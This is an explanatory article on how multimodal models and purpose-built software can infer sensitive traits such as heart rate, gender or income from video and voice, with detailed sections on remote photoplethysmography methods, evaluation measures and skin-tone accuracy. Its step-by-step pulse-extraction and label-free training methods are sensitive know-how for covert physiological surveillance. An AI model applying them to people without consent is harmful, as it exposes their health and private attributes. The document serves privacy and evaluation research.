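# Detecting Unintended Inference Abilities in Multimodal Models: Heartbeats in Video and Other Incidental Signals

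## What an unintended inference ability is

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and shifts its colour too slightly for the eye to notice, but software can work out a person's heart rate from those shifts in an ordinary video call. This technique is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Vedernikov, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried it on real work meetings in *Analyzing Participants' Engagement during Online Meetings Using Unsupervised Remote Photoplethysmography*. Social-services employees met on Zoom in groups of seven to nine, with a consultant, while webcams filmed their faces and a pulse oximeter, a sensor that touches the skin, recorded their true heart rate. The model learned to reconstruct the pulse from video without any sensor readings. The researchers then used the recovered pulse to estimate how engaged each person was in the meeting.

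Someone wearing a skin sensor knows they are being measured, but most people on a video call would not. As *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (2025) points out, software can infer heart rate and stress level from a face video without consent. The software in the Zoom study at least had one declared purpose. A general-purpose multimodal model, which takes in images, sound or video along with text, might acquire the same ability as a by-product of learning to describe scenes or answer questions, and its developers might never check for it.

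The pulse in a video call is an *incidental signal*, meaning information about a person that a recording contains even though it was made for another purpose. Voice recordings contain signs of the speaker's age and health, and X-rays contain cues to the patient's race. One recording can contain several such signals. A video call, for example, also captures light from the screen reflecting off the caller's face. In *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses these reflections to identify which of 28 popular applications the caller is using, with 99.32% accuracy in tests with 24 people in 13 indoor settings.

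A *sensitive attribute* is a fact about a person whose disclosure can harm them, such as health, race, income or home location. Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, gives special protection to a narrower set of attributes, which includes health, ethnic origin and religious belief but not income. A list of protected facts also misses the harm that can come from combining harmless ones. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attributes visible in images into four levels of severity. It places age, gender, occupation and location cues on the third level, for details that can identify a person only in combination. It cites the classic result that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

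An *unintended inference ability* is a model's ability to estimate an attribute better than a fair baseline, even though its developers did not train it to do so. This is harder to establish than it looks, because it requires knowing both what blind guessing would score and what was in the training data. Outsiders rarely know the training data for commercial models. A speech model that identifies accents well, for example, may have been trained on accent labels.

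### Five questions

The claim that a model "can read" someone's pulse or age from a recording may mean several things, and evidence for one often does not support another. It helps to ask five questions separately.

1. Is the signal in the recording?
2. Does it survive the model's preprocessing?
3. Does the model's internal activity encode it?
4. Can the model report it when a user asks?
5. Does it affect the model's outputs when nobody asks?

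A viewer cannot tell whether a recording contains the signal just by looking at it. Privacy researchers have built tools that remove or alter the pulse in a face video without visibly changing the face, so two clips that look identical may differ in their pulse signal.

Preprocessing is everything that happens to a recording before the model receives it, such as shrinking frames, dropping most of them, or cutting sound into pieces. It can destroy a signal completely. For example, many voice assistants transcribe speech and then pass only the text to a language model. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) excludes such systems from its tests because the language model's output cannot depend on tone of voice when its only input is a transcript.

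To find out what a model encodes, researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts an attribute from the larger model's internal activity without changing the larger model. Probes often recover information that the model's answers fail to reflect. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied two vision-language models' mistakes about the colour, material or shape of objects. They estimate that the model had encoded the visual evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar gap on 83 images. Probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished altered pictures from unaltered ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' answers rarely changed. The study chose those images because one of the models hardly reacted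 to them, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to ordinary pictures. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, place probes on the image encoder, on the layer that connects it to the language model and on the language model's output. Comparing the probes' results with the final answer can show where information is lost.

This work shows that a wrong answer, or no answer, is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, though none of the work concerned personal traits.

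A model can also report a signal without acting on it. Bartelds and colleagues had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four ended the call in all five runs, just as they did with a calm caller. Yet when the researchers played the opening clip and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four distinguished the crying voice from the calm one. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes in 20 of 20 runs for the crying voice and in none for the calm one. A text model that received only the words never answered yes, so the information must have come from the voice.

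A model's answers can also change with the speaker's voice, even when the model hasn't been asked to consider the voice. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) compares answers to spoken questions from male and female voices. In five of six models, the answers diverged slightly more when "Cannot be determined" was an option. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), by contrast, spoken input moved models towards answers suited to a child whether or not a child was speaking. The shift did not reliably track the speaker's age, and the study suggests that training on speech favours a conversational style. Only a comparison that varies one attribute of the speaker and holds everything else constant can show whether the answers depend on that attribute.

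If a model correctly reports an attribute when a user asks, and the answer came only from the relevant signal, then that signal was in the recording, survived preprocessing and reached the model's internal activity. But a model may also encode an attribute it never reports, and an attribute it refuses to name may still affect its answers to other questions.

### Why training yields abilities nobody planned

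Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to lower its error on the training task, without restricting which features the model can learn to detect. Suppose a model is trained to write captions, and some captions mention an old man. Skin texture and posture help predict those words, so the model will tend to learn to detect them, even if nobody intended it to estimate age.

A model can learn to represent an attribute that hardly helps with its training task. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small image network to classify faces as male or female. Race and gender were almost statistically unrelated in their photographs, with a Cramér's V of 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). They then trained a second network to predict race from the activity of the first network's last layer. It was right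 for 62.2% of faces, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. When they retrained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, the accuracy of race prediction stayed between 60.8% and 62.0%, so the classifier did not need to compare races during training to represent the difference.

It is less clear why this happens. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of a gender classifier and a race classifier become similar very soon in training, which suggests that both learn the same general visual features. They conjecture that varied data pushes a network to learn such features, because a gender classifier trained on images of 500 people ended up further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people. This is weak evidence, since distance from the starting state does not measure what a network has learned about race.

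They also tried to train the unwanted information away. With both methods, the second network's accuracy on race was still about 53%, well above the baseline. But for a network that sorted scenes into indoor and outdoor, one method cut the accuracy of naming the exact type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% baseline, while lowering accuracy on the main task by 1.6 points. The paper's broad conclusion, that censoring cannot suppress what a model has overlearned, holds better for some attributes than for others.

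The general argument establishes only what training may produce. Training does not reinforce a feature that fails to lower the error further, and a simpler cue can make a feature redundant. Captions almost never mention anyone's pulse, so training on them does little to teach a model to track it. The words of a conversation often reveal enough about a speaker that the sound of the voice adds little.

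### Purpose-built detection, recall and stereotyped guessing

Three other things can be mistaken for an unintended inference ability. One is a detector built on purpose. McDuff, Su and colleagues (2025) at Google developed a system called PHRM on 225,773 face videos from 495 people so that a smartphone could measure heart rate in everyday use. PHRM's success shows that the pulse can be detected in those videos, but not that a model without such training would ever detect it.

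A model may also recognise a person and recall a stored fact. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, showed models photographs of celebrities and asked for facts such as the name of the spouse. To say whom Robin Williams married, a model has to identify him in the photograph and then retrieve the answer from what it learned in training. The difference between recall and inference matters for privacy because, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Memorization*, memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any input. In their example, GPT-4 correctly placed the writer of an anonymous comment in Melbourne because the comment mentioned waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. In practice, recall and inference are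 hard to separate completely. Cohen and colleagues removed questions that the picture alone could answer, but they concede that a national-team shirt still reveals an athlete's native language.

The hardest case to exclude is stereotyped guessing, in which the model answers from a *confounder*, a cue that merely tends to accompany the attribute. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra et al., 2026) tested whether five speech models could identify the speaker's gender when male and female synthetic voices read passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine topics. OpenAI's gpt-audio was wrong in 2% of cases when the topic matched the stereotype for the voice's gender and in 90% when it clashed. An evaluator who tested only the matching clips would have wrongly concluded that the model could reliably tell gender from voice.

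A model that ignored the voice would still do well when the topic suggests the right answer, so the 2% does not quite prove Liu and colleagues' claim that the model had the acoustic evidence and overrode it. The neutral passages are a better test. On those, gpt-audio erred in 29% of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Live in 3%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so both models used some information from the voice.

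### Measures and baselines

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. It means little without a *constant-guess baseline*, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 70 of 100 voice clips come from non-smokers, always answering "non-smoker" scores 70%, and a model at 74% beats that by four points. Vedernikov and colleagues report 94% accuracy in sorting engagement into low, medium and high from pulse features alone. Of their 35,390 labelled intervals, 23,069 were medium, so on that mix always answering "medium" would score 65%, compared with 33% for picking one of the three classes at random.

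Real models sometimes give one answer almost every time. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes a test on 180 clips, 30 for each of six accents, in which 171 of the 180 answers were "Mainstream US English". One model scored 16.7% on accent, exactly the score it would get by always giving the same answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, check for this directly by giving the model empty audio and recording which answer it favours without evidence.

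For quantities such as heart rate, the usual measure is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average size of the difference between the estimate and the true value. If the true rates are 60, 75 and 90 beats per minute (bpm) and the estimates are 63, 73 and 94, the errors are 3, 2 and 4 bpm, and the MAE is 3 bpm. Guessing 75 every time would give errors of 15, 0 and 15 bpm, for an MAE of 10 bpm. *Percentage error* divides each error by the true value, which gives 5%, 2.7% and 4.4% here, or about 4% on average. By this measure, an error of 3 bpm counts twice as much at a heart rate of 60 bpm as at 120.

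How good a mean absolute error (MAE) is depends on how much the true values vary. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* (Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris, 2026) compared webcam estimates with an electrocardiogram in 18 people and found an MAE of 3.40 bpm for ten-second clips and 0.81 bpm for 100-second clips. The true rates averaged about 80 bpm, with a standard deviation of 11.83. If the rates followed a bell curve, always guessing 80 would have given an MAE of roughly 9 bpm.

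Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and the evaluator picks the threshold for a yes. The ROC curve plots the share of people with the attribute who are correctly flagged against the share of people without it who are wrongly flagged, as the threshold changes. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people with a disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a person who has the disease with one who doesn't, and the person with the disease scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. When the attribute is rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUC is high. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, a threshold that catches 80% of them and wrongly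 flags 20% of the others gives 8 true alarms and 198 false ones.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system answers rather than abstaining or refusing. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 80 of them right has 80% accuracy at 10% coverage, so it answers only 8% of all cases correctly (0.8 × 0.1). That system is nearly useless as a product, but it may still be a privacy risk because it has disclosed something about 80 people.

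Scores that count refusals as failures can understate a model's ability to make an inference. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the speaker's correct income category for 34.6% of clips, compared with 61.2% for the top model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash. But Gemini refused 46.3% of the time, while Qwen almost never refused. When Gemini did answer, it was right in about 64% of cases, slightly more often than Qwen, though those clips may have been easier.

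## How a camera picks up a heartbeat

Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood through the arteries, and the small vessels in the skin widen, then narrow again before the next wave arrives. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light. The review *Smartphones and Video Cameras* explains that absorption is highest when the vessels are fullest and lowest when they are emptiest, so the face darkens and brightens very slightly with each beat. Ordinary video stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the change is often smaller than one step on that scale.

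Doctors had measured the same change with contact sensors since the 1930s. In *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008) showed that a consumer camera could measure it in ordinary room light. The pulse appeared in the red, green and blue channels. It was strongest in green because haemoglobin absorbs green light more than red, and green reaches deeper into the skin than blue.

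The strength of the green signal was hard to explain because most green light turns back near the capillaries, above the small arteries that pulse. One group of researchers proposed that the arteries rhythmically squeeze the surrounding tissue and that the camera picks up this squeezing rather than the blood volume itself. Moço, Stuijk and de Haan (2018), in *New insights into the origin of remote PPG signals in visible light and infrared*, defended the older account that the camera picks up blood volume. They pressed the skin of 15 people hard enough to block the pulse in its upper layers. Relative to red, the green signal fell to about a quarter of its former size, while the infrared signal barely changed. This is consistent with green light picking up vessels in the upper skin and longer wavelengths reaching deeper ones. Their simulations also suggest that the total returning light can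 vary with the beat even if only a small fraction of it reaches a pulsing artery, which could explain the strong green signal. The pressure experiment is the better evidence because they tuned some of the simulation's settings to their own measurements.

The dispute hardly matters for measuring heart rate, since either mechanism repeats once per beat. But squeezed tissue would make the blood in the veins pulse too, which would make blood oxygen calculations inaccurate.

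### From pixels to beats per minute

The classic procedure starts by finding the face. Software locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes in every frame, so the measured patch of skin moves with the head. The patch usually includes the forehead and cheeks and leaves out the eyes, mouth and background.

The next step is to average the skin pixels in each frame, which turns the video into three series of numbers, one per colour. Averaging makes the pulse readable by reducing camera noise. Suppose a heartbeat changes the brightness of the skin by 0.2 grey levels, and random camera noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 2 levels. In a single pixel, the noise is ten times as large as the pulse. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging *n* pixels divides its standard deviation by the square root of *n*. With 10,000 pixels, the noise falls to 2/100, or 0.02 levels,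 and the pulse is ten times as large as the noise.

The noise keeps a brightness change of 0.2 grey levels from being lost when pixel values are rounded to whole levels. It scatters the values across the rounding boundaries, so when the true brightness rises by 0.2, a few more pixels round up and the average rises by about 0.2 as well.

Averaging does not reduce disturbances that all the pixels share. If a lamp's flicker changes the brightness of the whole face by 1 level, the change is still 1 level after averaging, which is five times the pulse. Compression causes a related problem because it stores blocks of pixels approximately, so the pixels' errors are no longer independent.

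To remove shared disturbances, the third step combines the three colours. A change in lighting and a change in blood volume alter red, green and blue in different proportions, so a suitable combination can cancel one and keep the other. A standard method is POS, short for "plane orthogonal to skin", which Wang, den Brinker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Algorithmic Principles of Remote PPG*. It works on short windows of about 1.6 seconds. Within each window, it divides every colour by its own average to give the normalised values Rₙ, Gₙ and Bₙ, and then computes two signals:

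S₁ = Gₙ − Bₙ

S₂ = Gₙ + Bₙ − 2Rₙ

The pulse estimate *h* is a weighted sum of the two, where σ is the standard deviation over the window:

h = S₁ + (σ(S₁) / σ(S₂)) × S₂

If the room gets 1% brighter, all three normalised colours rise by 1%, and both S₁ and S₂ stay at zero. Glare is harder to remove, because white light reflecting off the skin adds the same *absolute* amount to each colour. If the skin has average values of 200 for red, 150 for green and 100 for blue, and a turn of the head adds 3 levels of glare to each, red rises by 1.5%, green by 2% and blue by 3%, so S₁ = −1% and S₂ = +2%. The standard deviation of S₁ is half that of S₂, so *h* = −1% + ½ × 2% = 0, and the glare cancels.

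The pulse remains in *h* because it moves S₁ and S₂ in the same direction. Suppose that between beats, as blood drains from the skin, red brightens by 0.05%, green by 0.15% (about 0.2 levels) and blue by 0.10%. Then S₁ is 0.05% and S₂ is 0.15%. The glare is so much larger than the pulse that the weight stays close to ½, so *h* is about 0.125%. Some real disturbances, such as coloured light or a shadow that crosses only half the face, do not follow the assumed pattern and leave a residue in *h*.

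The fourth step discards frequencies outside the plausible range of heart rates, commonly keeping 40 to 180 bpm (0.66 to 3 cycles per second). This removes slow drift and much of the movement from breathing and talking, but it also prevents the software from reporting a pulse outside that range, such as an athlete's resting pulse of 38 bpm.

Finally, a Fourier transform splits the remaining signal into frequencies, and the software reports the strongest one as the heart rate. Longer clips give more closely spaced frequencies. In eight seconds of video, they are 1/8 of a cycle per second apart, or 7.5 bpm. The possible readings near a normal pulse are 67.5, 75 and 82.5 bpm, so a true rate of 72 is reported as 75. Interpolating between these points can locate a single clean peak much more precisely, but separating two similar rhythms, such as a pulse of 72 bpm and a head nodding 76 times a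 minute, requires a longer recording. This fits the finding by Finotti and colleagues that 100-second clips gave much smaller errors than ten-second ones.

### Neural networks in place of the formulas

POS is based on what its designers knew about skin and light. From 2018 on, researchers increasingly trained neural networks to learn the combination from data. Niu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the progression from DeepPhys, the first convolutional network for the task, through PhysNet, whose learned filters span time as well as space, to more recent designs that can relate distant moments in a clip. Usually, volunteers wear a pulse sensor while a camera films them, and training adjusts the network until its output rises and falls with the sensor's reading.

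The networks replaced the averaging and the colour formula, but much of the old procedure remains. Speth, Vance and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of Physiological Signals from Video*, still use landmark software to crop the face, which they shrink to 64 by 64 pixels. Their network takes 120 frames, or four seconds, and returns one number per frame. To get a heart rate from these numbers, they find the strongest frequency between 40 and 180 bpm, as before.

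Networks do best on videos that resemble their training data. One of Speth and colleagues' test sets, DDPM, consists of long interviews with 86 people who were trying to deceive the interviewer and who moved their heads naturally. The POS formula had a mean absolute error of 9.03 bpm on these interviews. PhysNet's error was 3.96 bpm when it was trained on other people from DDPM, but 18.58 bpm, about twice that of POS, when it was trained on UBFC-rPPG, where people sit almost still.

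### Learning the pulse without heart-rate labels

Sensor readings are awkward to train on because the sensor and camera clocks may be out of sync, and the pulse wave reaches the fingertip and the face at different times. This gave researchers a practical reason to try training without them. An early attempt, *The Way to My Heart Is Through Contrastive Learning* (Gideon and Stent, 2021), used the fact that speeding up a clip changes the pulse rate but not the look of the face, so a network must use rhythm to tell the two versions apart.

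Speth and colleagues dropped the comparison between clips. Their network never receives a heart rate, and the training penalises its output wave only for failing to look like *some* pulse. There are three penalties, all of which use the wave's power at each frequency:

- The *bandwidth* penalty is the share of total power that lies outside 40 to 180 bpm.
- The *sparsity* penalty is the share of the power inside that band that lies more than 6 bpm from the strongest frequency. It favours a steady rhythm.
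- The *variance* penalty adds up the frequency profiles of a batch of 20 clips and measures how far the total is from an even spread over the band.

Suppose a wave has 10 units of power, of which 2 fall outside the band, 6 lie close to the peak and 2 lie elsewhere inside the band. The bandwidth penalty is 2/10, or 0.2, and the sparsity penalty is 2/8, or 0.25. A network could bring both penalties to zero by ignoring the video and producing a perfect 70-bpm wave every time. The variance penalty prevents this by penalizing a batch whose power is all at one frequency instead of spread over the band.

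None of this refers to blood or skin. Speth and colleagues' explanation is that a network of limited size can't learn a separate solution for each clip. It has to learn one feature that gives a steady rhythm in nearly all of them, and in their videos the only such feature is the pulse. Talking, smiling and changes in light may be rhythmic in one clip but not in the next.

On UBFC-rPPG, the network trained this way had an error of 0.59 bpm, compared with 0.55 for PhysNet trained on sensor readings. The gap was wider on the harder interviews, at 5.87 bpm against 3.96. The bandwidth penalty mattered most. Alone it gave an error of 3.08 bpm on UBFC-rPPG, while every combination without it was off by more than 22 bpm. So when people sit still, training a network to find something that varies 40 to 180 times a minute is enough to estimate their pulse fairly closely.

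The method is still sensitive to how the network is trained. During training, Speth and colleagues randomly cropped, mirrored and brightened the clips and changed their speed. When they left out these alterations in a supplementary experiment on PURE, another small laboratory dataset, the error rose from 0.61 to 33.86 bpm. Error also rose, to 3.29 bpm, when they stopped penalising power at twice the main frequency. A pulse wave is not a pure sine wave and has some power at that frequency, so the network sometimes gave double the true rate.

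A steady rhythm is not always a heartbeat, however. Li and Yin (2023), in *Contactless Pulse Estimation Leveraging Pseudo Labels and Self Supervision*, warn that networks trained without labels often pick up irrelevant rhythms when people move or the video is compressed. Niu and colleagues give as examples rhythmic head-shaking and flickering light, which are usually much stronger than the pulse and appear across the whole face.

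The pulse causes only faint variation in the face signal, so *FCUS-rPPG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks how strongly the original signal varies at the frequency the network has picked. If the variation is too large to be a pulse, the clip doesn't count towards training. Without this check, training failed on one or both of two difficult datasets, depending on the random order of the clips. With it and several other changes, the network needs only one pass through the data. Training on UBFC-rPPG took 40 seconds, compared with just over four hours for the method of Speth and colleagues on the same machine.

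The network has only about 8,500 parameters, though other software finds the face and the network receives averages of facial regions. After training on UBFC-rPPG, it had an error of 0.55 bpm on videos of people speaking and moving their heads, and 8.96 bpm on phone videos that included walking and poor light. Its lead over earlier methods may be somewhat smaller than the published comparison suggests, because Li and colleagues average over 30-second segments, while some of the older figures they quote, including those of Speth and colleagues, come from ten-second windows.

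Niu and colleagues edit the video to test whether a rhythm is a real pulse. Their system extracts a supposed pulse, changes the skin colours to cancel exactly that wave, and runs the extraction again. A real pulse should disappear, while a rhythm from head movement should remain. The signal from a coloured light flickering on the face might also disappear, so the training separately penalises any signal that appears in the background. The main version relies partly on labels, because its editing tool was trained with sensor readings. A second version uses POS estimates instead.

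### What this implies for models trained on general video

A developer can't assume that a model is unable to read a pulse just because its training data contained no heart rates. Speth and colleagues also trained their network on HKBU-MARs, a collection of ten-second clips with no pulse readings, made for research on detecting people who wear masks to fool face recognition. The resulting network had an error of 1.08 bpm on UBFC-rPPG, though it failed on the interviews, with an error above 20 bpm. The model doesn't need to be large either, if 8,500 parameters are enough once the face has been found.

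The label-free training used no heart rates, but researchers still guided the model toward the pulse. They chose the frequency band, cropped the faces, kept the frame rate high and wrote penalties that favored a steady rhythm. Like Google's PHRM, the resulting detector learned the pulse because its training objective was designed for that purpose, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on general video would pick up the pulse by itself.

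The usual training objectives for general models do little to encourage learning the pulse. Suppose a model learns by predicting missing pixels. In the example above, the pulse swings by 0.2 grey levels from peak to trough. If it follows a sine wave, its variance is 0.1²/2, or 0.005, while the variance of the camera noise is 2², or 4. Predicting the pulse perfectly would therefore lower the squared error on skin pixels by only about one part in 800, and learning other features of the scene would lower it more. Niu and colleagues make the same point about networks that learn by reconstruction, where the training strongly favours textures and lighting instead. One such system, rPPG-MAE, reads the pulse very accurately, but only after further training on labelled videos, and its input is colour averages from the face rather than raw frames.

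The training videos are a further obstacle. Speth and colleagues tried their method on 34,029 celebrity clips from YouTube, and the network never found the pulse. They think compression probably removed the signal entirely, but their supplementary analysis supports a weaker conclusion. The signal that POS extracted from these clips was much noisier than in the laboratory sets, but it may still have been present, and differences in lighting and movement could also explain some of the noise. Still, the network failed on the kind of video that general models learn from, even though it was built to look for a pulse. Training rewards a general model less for finding a pulse, and the model often receives far fewer frames. Following a pulse of up to 180 bpm takes more than six frames a second.

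It is thus easy to train a model to detect a pulse, but there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce this ability. This is an argument about likelihood, and only tests of actual models can show whether they have it.

### Breathing, heartbeat timing and blood pressure

Researchers look for other quantities in the same recordings, and the evidence for them is uneven.

*Breathing* is the best supported of these. Speth, Vance and colleagues (2024) report in *SiNC+* that their label-free method also finds breathing once they shift the frequency band to slower rhythms. This makes sense because breathing also repeats, though less regularly than the pulse, and visibly moves the body. A network searching for a slow rhythm can use the movement of the shoulders or head instead of skin colour, so hiding the colour signal would not stop it.

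*Heart-rate variability* is the variation in time from one beat to the next, which researchers use as a sign of stress and general health. Measuring it requires timing individual beats, because different patterns of beats can have the same average rate. Intervals of 750, 850 and 800 milliseconds average 800, or 75 bpm, and so do three intervals of exactly 800. A camera method could therefore measure the average heart rate perfectly and still measure variability wrongly. At 30 frames a second, the frames are 33 milliseconds apart, which is about the size of the differences being measured, so the software has to estimate when each beat falls between frames. Li and colleagues name variability as one use of their signal but test only average rates. The sparsity penalty may even make variability harder to measure, since it favors evenly spaced beats.

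The case for *blood pressure* is weaker still, because pressure leaves no rhythm of its own in the video for software to read. *Smartphones and Video Cameras* describes an indirect method that uses a logarithmic equation to estimate pressure from heart rate and pulse volume. Heart rate is easy to measure, but the apparent pulse volume also depends on the person's skin, the lighting and the camera. A method that works for one person with a finger pressed against a phone may need recalibrating for another, and filming a face from across a desk adds further uncertainty.

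The standard way to measure blood oxygen is to compare the pulse at red and infrared wavelengths, as Moço and colleagues explain. Most webcams and phone cameras filter out infrared, so an ordinary video call lacks the infrared signal.

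## How accurate camera pulse readings are, and for whom

Software can measure a pulse to within 1 bpm when people sit almost still in front of a good camera. Everyday video is harder because people walk, talk, hold phones at odd angles and move between sunlight and dark rooms. The largest test in such conditions is Google's 2026 *Nature* study of PHRM, its heart-rate system for smartphones.

### Google's study of everyday phone use

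*Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) describes how a Google team developed PHRM with over 350,000 clips from nearly 700 people. In the laboratory, the team filmed people in different lighting and at different activity levels while an electrocardiogram recorded their true heart rate. The team trained PHRM on 365 of these people and tested it on another 104.

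Another 231 people then installed an app on their own phones and wore an electrocardiogram chest strap for eight days. Each time face recognition unlocked the phone, the app recorded eight seconds of video. Participants reviewed their clips every evening before agreeing to upload them. The team graded skin colour on the ten-step Monk scale and made sure at least a third of the participants had dark skin (steps 8 to 10).

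PHRM gives each estimate a confidence score and discards those that score too low, a step called confidence gating. The remaining estimates had an average percentage error of 6.09% on 101 people from the everyday study whose data the team had kept out of training. The error was 5.04% for light skin, 5.12% for medium skin and 7.84% for dark skin. At a true rate of 80 bpm, these errors are about 4, 4 and 6 bpm.

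Individual readings can be further off. PHRM read 0.64 bpm too low on average, and about 95% of its errors should fall between −11.3 and 10.3 bpm (the 95% limits of agreement). At a true rate of 70 bpm, most readings would therefore fall between 59 and 80. A single reading can distinguish rest from exercise, but it can't reliably detect a rise of 5 bpm.

The team aimed for less than 10% error in every skin-tone group, in line with industry standards. None of the 15 leading published models it also tested met that target for all skin tones, either in the laboratory or in everyday use. The comparison after gating may favour PHRM, because the team used PHRM's own confidence score to select the clips, but PHRM also did better in the laboratory when all clips were included. Some of its lead may come from training on other people filmed in the same studies, since pulse-reading networks do best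 on video similar to their training data.

The 10% target is less demanding than it sounds. If everyday heart rates were distributed like those in the webcam study by Finotti and colleagues, always guessing the average would give an error of about 12%. The error would probably be larger in practice, because heart rates vary more in everyday life. Still, a model that only just meets the target might be only slightly more accurate than always guessing the average.

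PHRM also combines a day's readings into an estimate of resting heart rate, a marker of cardiovascular health. For the 90 participants who had at least 20 readings on one or more days, PHRM produced an estimate on 73.6% of their days. The estimates differed from those of a Fitbit tracker by 4.39 bpm on average. People with higher estimates were more likely to have a high body mass index and poor cardiovascular fitness, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Clips recorded when someone unlocks a phone can thus reveal something about their general health, though a correlation across a group is not enough to diagnose an individual.

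### Why dark skin gives fewer readings

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, lies mostly in the outer layer, above the blood vessels, so it absorbs light both on the way in and on the way out. Suppose the green brightness of light skin averages 150 levels and changes by 0.2 levels with each heartbeat. If more melanin halves the returning light and the camera does not compensate, the average falls to 75 and the change to 0.1. Some of the camera's noise stays the same in a darker picture, so the pulse becomes harder to distinguish from noise.

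*Evaluation of skin pigmentation effect on photoplethysmography signals* (Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou, 2025) isolated the effect of pigment with an artificial finger. The researchers pumped dyed fluid through a silicone vessel and covered the finger with a pale, medium or dark silicone skin. With red light, the pulse made up 0.278% of the returning signal under pale skin, 0.149% under medium skin and 0.065% under dark skin. With infrared light, it fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.361% under pale skin to 0.135% under dark skin. The pigment must have weakened the pulsing part of the signal more than the rest, because dimming all the returning light equally would have left these percentages unchanged.

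Green light gave no detectable pulse under the medium and dark skins, but this result probably exaggerates the problem. The artificial vessel lay deeper than the small vessels of real skin, and the fluid lacked haemoglobin's strong absorption of green light. The experiment also used a sensor touching the finger instead of a camera. Google's results show that a camera can often read the pulse of people with dark skin.

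Teasley and Poh report that PHRM produced a reading most often for people with light skin, less often for those with medium skin, and least often for those with dark skin. Confidence gating therefore turns part of the difference in error into a difference in coverage, the share of cases that get an answer. They do not give the success rates, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 clips from each of two groups. Some clips contain a clear pulse, and others are so noisy that the pulse estimate is off by 25% on average. The gate discards all the noisy clips and keeps the rest.

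| Invented example | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clips (average error) | 800 (4%) | 400 (5%) |
| Noisy clips (average error) | 200 (25%) | 600 (25%) |
| Error without gating | 8.2% | 17% |
| Error with gating | 4% | 5% |
| Coverage with gating | 80% | 40% |

Gating shrinks the gap in error from 8.8 percentage points to 1, but people with dark skin now get half as many readings. Reporting only the errors after gating would make the system look almost equally good for both groups.

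The missing readings are a loss for a health service. They also protect people's privacy, but much less when someone is filmed repeatedly. If a phone records 200 clips of its owner a day, a system with 40% coverage still obtains 80 pulse readings. The same system would miss most people it filmed only once.

### What earlier studies found about skin tone

Before Google's study, most evidence on skin tone came from small groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender* (Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, 2020) combined three datasets, with 417 videos of 73 people in total. It classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). With CHROM, a colour formula similar to POS, the mean absolute error was between 2.14 and 4.23 bpm for types I to V but 13.58 bpm for type VI.

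Only two of the 73 people had type VI skin, and they appeared in four videos. Both came from a dataset in which researchers had provoked emotional reactions, so facial movement may have added to the error. Movement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the type IV videos came from the same dataset and type IV had the lowest error. Nowara and colleagues also tested a neural network trained mainly on people with skin types II and III. It gave the clearest signal of any method on types II to IV and the least clear on type VI.

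Chari, Kabra and colleagues (2020) found a smaller gap in *Diverse R-PPG*, a study of 54 people filmed with smartphones. Averaging the signal over the face gave an error of 3.94 bpm for light skin, 4.14 for medium and 6.20 for dark. A common refinement, which gives more weight to the parts of the face with the clearest signal, lowered the error for light skin by 0.08 bpm but raised it for dark skin by 1.04. A developer who tested only on light-skinned people would have adopted this refinement as an improvement. The researchers' own method reduced the error for all three groups, but the error was still 5.65 bpm for dark skin, compared with 3.74 for light skin.

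*Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods* (Dasari, Arul Prakash and colleagues, 2021) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers filmed people outside the laboratory in India and Sierra Leone and compared 44 from each country. Skin tone differed significantly between the two groups, but the distributions of pulse readings from five methods did not. The researchers suggested that skin tone may not be a critical source of bias.

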